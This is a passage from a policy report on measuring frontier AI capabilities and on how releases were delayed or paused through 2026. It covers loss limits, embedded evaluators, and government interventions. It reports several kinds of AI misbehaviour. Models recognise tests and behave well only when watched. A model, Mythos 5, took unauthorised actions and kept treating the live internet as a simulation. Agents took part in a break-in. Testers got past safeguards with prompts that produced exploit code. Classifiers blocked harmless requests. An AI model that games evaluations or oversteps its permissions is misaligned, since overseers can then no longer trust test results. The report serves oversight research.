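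The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. If an automatic grader is less reliable in Telugu than in English, a difference in scores may come from the grader instead of the model being tested. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture, more testing of the grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

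The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on methodological problems rather than ranking the models.

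UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, named nine participants in the third exercise, and the United States was not among them. Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* reports ten participating countries, so the British list may be incomplete.

The first two exercises could not have delayed a release, because anyone could already download the models. They helped the institutes learn which test details to settle in advance.

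The network then made measurement its main purpose. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed a new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The new name omits "safety". The American institute, CAISI, hosted the meeting and invited companies. The standards agency NIST (2026), which includes CAISI, described a "preliminary consensus" on automated tests that reflected much of CAISI's work.

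UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported on the discussion before the AI summit in India in February 2026. UK AISI (2026) later published a link to the network's best-practice document. Common methods would make test results from London and Tokyo easier to compare. Governments would still have to decide what score is too high, which is harder to agree on because the decision can cost a company money.

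### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested a limit that does not depend on choosing tasks. He proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He published OpenAI's own figures even though competitors can see from them where the company stands.

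A model reads text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2.

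OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers promise not to cross a limit based on loss and other measures until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gave was finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

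Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an "excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks in using it for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.
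- A company can change the number by altering its training methods or the format of the evaluation.
- A limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The figures for OpenAI's models show the first drawback. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
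| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Most of the progress in that period came from work done after pretraining.

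Lower loss doesn't even guarantee more accurate predictions. For example, two models might each answer two questions that have two possible answers. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 both times, so it picks correctly twice, with an average loss of about 0.67. The other gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.49, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is about 0.36. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity will not always select the more accurate model.

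Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a loss of 1.0 per token, the second has a loss of 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to the threshold. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. But each company also measures loss on its own code, so for now only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

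*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that a reasonable third party could quite easily prepare a common dataset for measuring models' loss. The task would suit an international scientific body, since it requires neither legal powers nor a view on how dangerous a model is. The data would have to stay secret, because a company that trained on the text would get a misleadingly low loss. The body could collect new text for each measurement, or have an evaluator run the test inside the company.

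A secret dataset would not stop a company from making its loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick, though detecting subtler versions might require inspecting the training data and code.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company could keep finding better training methods while a limit stops it from using them. The company could then advance very quickly once the limit ends, or a rival could steal the methods. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and because companies could add further measures to it later. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, preferred caps on computing power or compulsory delays before a company deploys a model, arguing that companies would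 otherwise keep accumulating better algorithms.

A loss limit would apply during training, months before a model is released. It could delay the next generation of models, but a company with several finished models within the limit could still release all of them on schedule.

### Computing power, capability scores and AI-driven research

Computing power is easier to check than capability. Data centres are large, chip sales leave records, and a company can estimate a training run's computation before it starts. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model.

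However, the connection between computation and capability is weakening. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. California's law also counts later training, so it may still cover some of them, but a fixed threshold will miss more models as methods improve.

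Caputo (2025) warned early that year in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on pretraining scale would work less well as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. He cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, so a rule that ignored it would also have worked poorly.

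A capability index measures what models can do, whatever the training method. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using a method from educational testing. In simplified form, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Because the method estimates all of these together, it can compare models that took different tests.

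The result has a margin of error. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If a rule had set a limit at 156, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

The index's scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models but relies mainly on the company's own private tests. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes. An international body that adopted the index would need tests that companies hadn't trained their models on, and would have to replace those tests as models reached the top scores.

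Some researchers would rather measure how much AI contributes to its own development, since that contribution could speed up everything else. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes three measurements that Anthropic began to publish in September: the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power between activities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

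AI's contribution to research is hard to observe directly. Staff can say how much faster they work with AI, but METR (2026) found in a May review that Anthropic's survey of its employees provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Testing the models themselves doesn't fully solve the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

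### Who gets to measure inside a company

Most of these measurements need information that only the developer has. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and share their conclusions instead.

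Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details from their reports, but it cannot veto publication, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Such a delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model due to launch the next week.

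These terms are private agreements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. An evaluator with such a large joint project may find it awkward to publish a damaging result about its partner.

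METR took no payment from Anthropic for its recent assessment, but it has other ties to the industry. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such connections would have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few staff and objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The ban on vetoes only partly addresses these concerns, since an evaluator that expects to lose its access may become more cautious without being asked.

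### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

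They estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index alone, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when they included models from every developer. They guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

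METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

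The uncertainty matters because Anthropic has a threshold at almost exactly the same point. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads it as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

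Anthropic had also been more confident in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Without access to the private version, outsiders would not have known how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

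A less alarming explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason through reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. METR thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration, but not to most of what followed. Most of the evidence that would help readers choose between the two explanations is redacted.

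### Could an international body get the same access?

METR's assessment took about half a person-year of work. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take around a dozen full-time evaluators. An international body could afford that many, so the number of staff is not the main obstacle, although the body might struggle to recruit people with the right skills.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Anthropic redacted evidence to keep it from competitors, and it would probably be even more reluctant to show that evidence to a panel with members from many countries, including China and Russia. The American government might also object. The European Commission is the only outside body compared earlier that can demand the access employees have.

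An international body could more realistically set standards for how others measure AI capability. It could write a standard list of questions for embedded evaluators, require them to disclose redactions as METR did, and publish the answers from different companies side by side. It could also ask two evaluators to examine the same confidential evidence separately. If the evaluators agreed, governments that couldn't see the evidence would have more reason to trust their findings. Companies would still have to agree to this, or a government would have to make it a condition of sale.

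### Models that recognise a test

Better access doesn't help much if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues had already found this happening more often, and Pachocki expects it to increase further. Joint testing offers little protection, because ten institutes running the same recognisable test may all get the same misleading result.

In the worked example from the theory section, a model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a test catches 80 per cent of unsafe models. A model that passes has only a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. Now suppose that half of the unsafe models that would have failed recognise the test and behave well. The test then catches only 40 per cent of unsafe models, and the chance that a model is unsafe after passing rises to 6.6 per cent. Testing would still be better for society than releasing immediately (39.5 compared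 with 30), but a pass would be much less reassuring.

Because a model may recognise that it is being tested, a bad result is more informative than a good one. A model that breaks out of a test environment has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. If it stays inside, it may be unable to get out, or it may have stayed because it recognised the test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of the model's ordinary use, but they can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test.

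Pretraining loss is less vulnerable to this problem. It is calculated directly from the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, before the model has learned to act as an assistant. But loss is a poor guide to how the finished model will behave.

### Measurements that could hold up a release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which companies specify in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards. One way to test for such a capability is to have novices simulate part of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it. Comparing the two groups measures how much the model helps, which is closer to the actual risk than a score on written questions.

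The table gives a reasonable use for each measurement, given its present weaknesses.

| Measurement | Main weakness | Use in a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| A serious failure that a second team has reproduced | Testers may not find it in time | Delay until the company fixes it |
| Score on dangerous tasks under a fixed procedure | Margin of error and dependence on tools | Delay if the score could plausibly be above the threshold |
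| Passing a safety test | The model may have recognised the test | Part of the case for release, but not enough alone |
| Capability index | A range of several points and reliance on the chosen benchmarks | Select models for closer testing |
| Computing power | Misses models trained efficiently | Select models, together with another measure |
| Pretraining loss | Misses later training and differs between companies | Trigger a review before training continues |
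| Speed-up of research by AI | Plausible values from 1.3 to 3 | Trigger an inspection |

A rule about scores has to specify what happens near the threshold. In the hacking example, a cautious government could require a delay whenever the upper end of a model's margin of error reached 50 per cent. With 100 tasks, this would delay any model that solved 41 or more, including many that were really below the threshold. With 1,070 tasks, it would delay only models that solved about 47 per cent or more. Companies would then have a reason to help scientists build larger tests, because fewer of their models would be delayed by mistake.

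## The record of AI releases: what delayed them

AI companies have delayed, staged or withheld some of their most capable models since 2019. They usually made these decisions themselves and relied on their own tests. In June 2026, the US government intervened in two releases, and its scientists ran tests before the restrictions ended.

### From GPT-2 to the first government tests

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in stages because it worried that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It published a small version in February 2019 and the full one in November. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the delay came from general caution, not a specific finding, and that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

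OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. It spent the seven months testing and adjusting the model, with help from outside specialists. It also asked forecasters how the launch might intensify competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

Ireland's data protection authority delayed the EU launch of two AI products. In June 2023, Google postponed its chatbot Bard by a month after the authority complained that it had received too little information. A year later, Meta kept its AI assistant out of the EU for about nine months after the authority objected to Meta's plan to train models on users' posts. Neither dispute was about the dangers that AI safety scientists study. Showing that a model is dangerous takes a regulator much longer than noticing that a document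 is missing.

In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The American testers got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. They explicitly declined to judge whether the model was safe, so Anthropic had no recommendation to follow or reject.

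Both institutes also tested the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out in 2025. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen its defences, but mentions no delay. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent that July, the American institute found two security flaws, which the company fixed within a business day. A company has little reason to postpone a launch over a fault it can fix so quickly.

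OpenAI delayed publishing a model's weights that summer by about three weeks because it could not recall them afterward. Its staff trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI released the ordinary version on 5 August after concluding that even the dangerous one stayed below its threshold for high risk.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

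In early 2026, Anthropic's staff expected Claude Mythos Preview to be so capable that they reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, which they had not done for any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about.

Anthropic decided to give the model only to a small number of partners, who would use it to find and repair such flaws. The decision became public on 7 April. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require the restriction. The company had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low under that policy. It limited access anyway because a tool that helps defenders find flaws would also help attackers.

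Government organisations and other outsiders had tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic took their results into account in its overall assessment of risk. But the company attributes its decision to withhold the model to its own testing. The outside results may have confirmed the decision without prompting it.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Selected partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers blocked many harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In its account of improving the biology safeguards, Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

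### The US government intervenes

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to block a launch. Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

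The order was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the exploit. If so, the order blocked access to an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

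Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Scientists at CAISI, the American testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

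Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes users beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

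The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison is correct. An international scientific body could maintain the baseline for such comparisons, and would have less to gain than companies that score the faults in their own products. With a shared scale, officials might have asked for the comparison with older models before issuing the order. They might also have acted sooner on a finding that scored high.

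The government's next intervention was less formal. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month and planned a general launch, but on 26 June it released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected limits this strict. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the arrangement was a response to a government request, and objected to making it the "long-term default".

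CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had given permission and said that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". This was formally true, but the same government had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks before the limited release, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

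OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not specify the changes in that report, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra 13 days made the model safer.

### Did scientific bodies influence these decisions?

The table lists ten delayed or restricted releases and two earlier sets of government tests that caused no known delay.

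| Release | Delay or restriction | Who decided | Evidence | Part played by scientific institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nine months from the first version to the full one | OpenAI | General concern about misuse | Outside researchers studied it; no international body named |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Seven months between training and launch | OpenAI | Its own tests and outside specialists | No international body named |
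| Bard in the EU, 2023 | One month | Google, after the Irish regulator objected | Missing information on data protection | None named |
| Meta AI in the EU, 2024–25 | About nine months | Meta, after the Irish regulator objected | Use of people's posts for training | None named |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1, 2024 | No known delay | Anthropic and OpenAI | Tests before launch | British and American institutes tested jointly |
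| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | No known delay, but stronger safeguards | Anthropic | Weaknesses in classifiers | British and American institutes tested the safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks | OpenAI | Further tests of dangerous uses | No international body named |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected partners only | Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity tests | Government testers had access |
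| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days offline for Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Amazon researchers' report | CAISI tested the safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | 13 days with selected partners only | OpenAI, at the government's request | Concern about its cybersecurity abilities | CAISI tested it before the wider launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October launch called off | OpenAI | Its own tests | None named |
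| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Until misuse classifiers improve | Anthropic | Its own judgement of its safeguards | None named |

None of the companies or officials publicly credited an international scientific body with any of the ten delays. This doesn't prove that such bodies had no effect. The ten cases are not a random sample, since they include only delays that became public. Even if they were, finding no examples would be compatible with direct influence on up to 26 per cent of delays, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The table also can't show how often companies went ahead despite a warning.

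In the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases in June, CAISI's publicly reported role began after the government had imposed or requested restrictions, and its tests gave officials grounds to lift them. Both restrictions might have lasted longer without a competent testing institute, so better measurement can shorten a delay as well as cause one. CAISI belongs to the international network of AI institutes, so its staff may have used methods from the joint tests, but neither the government nor the companies said so.

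There is better evidence that an institute affected training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the British institute. The model continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after finding evidence that it had reached the live internet. The institute didn't order the pause, but without the test the fault might have appeared later, in ordinary use.

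This is indirect influence by a national institute. The record contains no evidence that the UN's scientific panel or the International AI Safety Report influenced any particular release.

### Calls to slow down

Most public calls for a slowdown have concerned the development of AI rather than its release. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted companies and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would oversee. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to pause, but did not propose an international scientific body.

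Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his AI company, xAI, that July. Pausing under defined conditions had more support among experts. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The letter's signatories had asked for a pause before any such capabilities had been detected.

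Amodei (2026) thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In his September essay, he compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, with models that can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, could greatly reduce the danger.

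On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause and wrote that it expected to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several companies in more than one country would have to agree to a pause, and someone would have to decide when it began and ended. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told CNN the industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

Anthropic called for a coordinated pause for frontier AI. An international scientific body could help define the conditions for starting and ending it, but Anthropic did not assign that task to an existing body. No organisation has the standing to call a pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic promised to organise discussions with other companies, researchers and officials, and released Fable 5 five days later.

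The *Pacing the Frontier* statement appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites an early count in which the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, although they included many of the companies' senior researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

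The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown, and they named no scientific body to lead the international work they wanted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, found the statement too mild. He doubted that security measures or oversight would help against machines that could rapidly improve themselves.

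OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator at OpenAI, suggested the pauses were a success for the statement. The break-in is a more likely cause of OpenAI's pause, because Altman said it had forced the company to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

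In September, Amodei proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators and then coordinate with other companies in democracies, and that democratic governments finally negotiate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access the following month, and the White House Accord included outside checks. Neither the Accord nor Amodei's proposal relies on an international scientific body.

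His November essay proposes an American law. Parekh explains that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. A government office or a licensed tester could then block either training or release. The law would also set capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching progress in safety. An international scientific body could supply the measurements for those thresholds, but Amodei leaves enforcement to national authorities.

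### Competition and antitrust law

Companies say competition is the main reason they don't slow down alone. They face the waiting game described in the theory section, with a lot of money at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market's value is tied to AI. A company that waits may lose customers and staff, and its shareholders may object.

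The companies could agree to wait, but this might be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A promise by rivals not to develop or release products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

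Safety may not be an adequate defence under US antitrust law. In 1978, engineers whose professional rules banned competitive bidding argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

The legal risk depends on how the pause works:

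| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops the others |
| Companies agree formally to pause together | High |

A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating would make companies trust a joint pause, but would also worry their lawyers because all three are evidence of an agreement. If a company lost in court, it could owe three times the damages it had caused. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials choose not to.

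Even so, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on all frontier companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. A company that agreed to this without protection from Congress would be taking a serious legal risk.

An international scientific body could help companies avoid this problem. If it published a finding that a particular ability was dangerous without a particular safeguard, each company could decide to wait without contacting the others. But no company could be sure the others would wait, and private discussions about how to respond would bring back the legal risk.

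Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring companies to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June, he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. Amodei's November proposals would have the same effect as such a law if Congress adopted them. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would tolerate. They had already opened an inquiry into their guidance for competitors.

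### Verification and China

An agreement that covers training or research is harder to check than one that covers only public launches. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training until development could continue safely. People could keep using current AI systems. The proposal depends heavily on verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

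Inspectors could look for large training runs in data centres, which are hard to hide. A ban on research would be harder to enforce, because a small team can work on a better training method with modest equipment. Scientists could help by defining which experiments count as dangerous, much as the Asilomar participants did for DNA, but only governments could let inspectors in.

Many American officials and executives also fear that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei shares this concern, but he replies to American critics that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and he also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety. Chinese officials may doubt that a country trying to limit their computing power is offering them a fair deal.

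He estimates, according to Parekh, that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China is seldom more than a year and may be only six months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. On these figures, a company that slows down alone is more likely to be overtaken by American competitors than by Chinese ones, and a US law could slow down all the American companies equally.

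### Could the companies simply stop?

Critics ask why companies that consider their work dangerous don't stop. Anthropic answered in June that a pause by one company would change which company was in front without giving the world a proper chance to decide what to do. If less careful companies caught up, everyone might be less safe.

This is a reasonable argument against one company stopping for years, but a weaker one against shorter delays, such as the one Anthropic chose in November. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build later ones, four to six times as long as the two weeks Anthropic has promised. The difference is a rough measure of how much more delay he would accept if his rivals had to wait too.

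In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself because of its incentives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had told investors about a $30 trillion market and was winning the race that Amodei described as dangerous. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Limits that a leading company helps to write might also suit it better than its smaller competitors.

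The companies' technical claims could be true even if both arguments are right. A scientific body could check those claims without deciding whether executives are sincere. For example, it could examine whether alignment methods improve during a pause. Without such checks, outsiders would know only that a company had waited, not whether it had used the time well.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

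On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two models responsible was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no release to delay.

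An invented example shows how withholding a model could leave the total risk unchanged. Suppose that internal use of a model causes one serious incident a year for every ten companies using it, and that releasing it would add two more through public misuse, for a total of three. If the companies withheld it but used it three times as heavily to develop its successor, and incidents rose in proportion, there would still be three.

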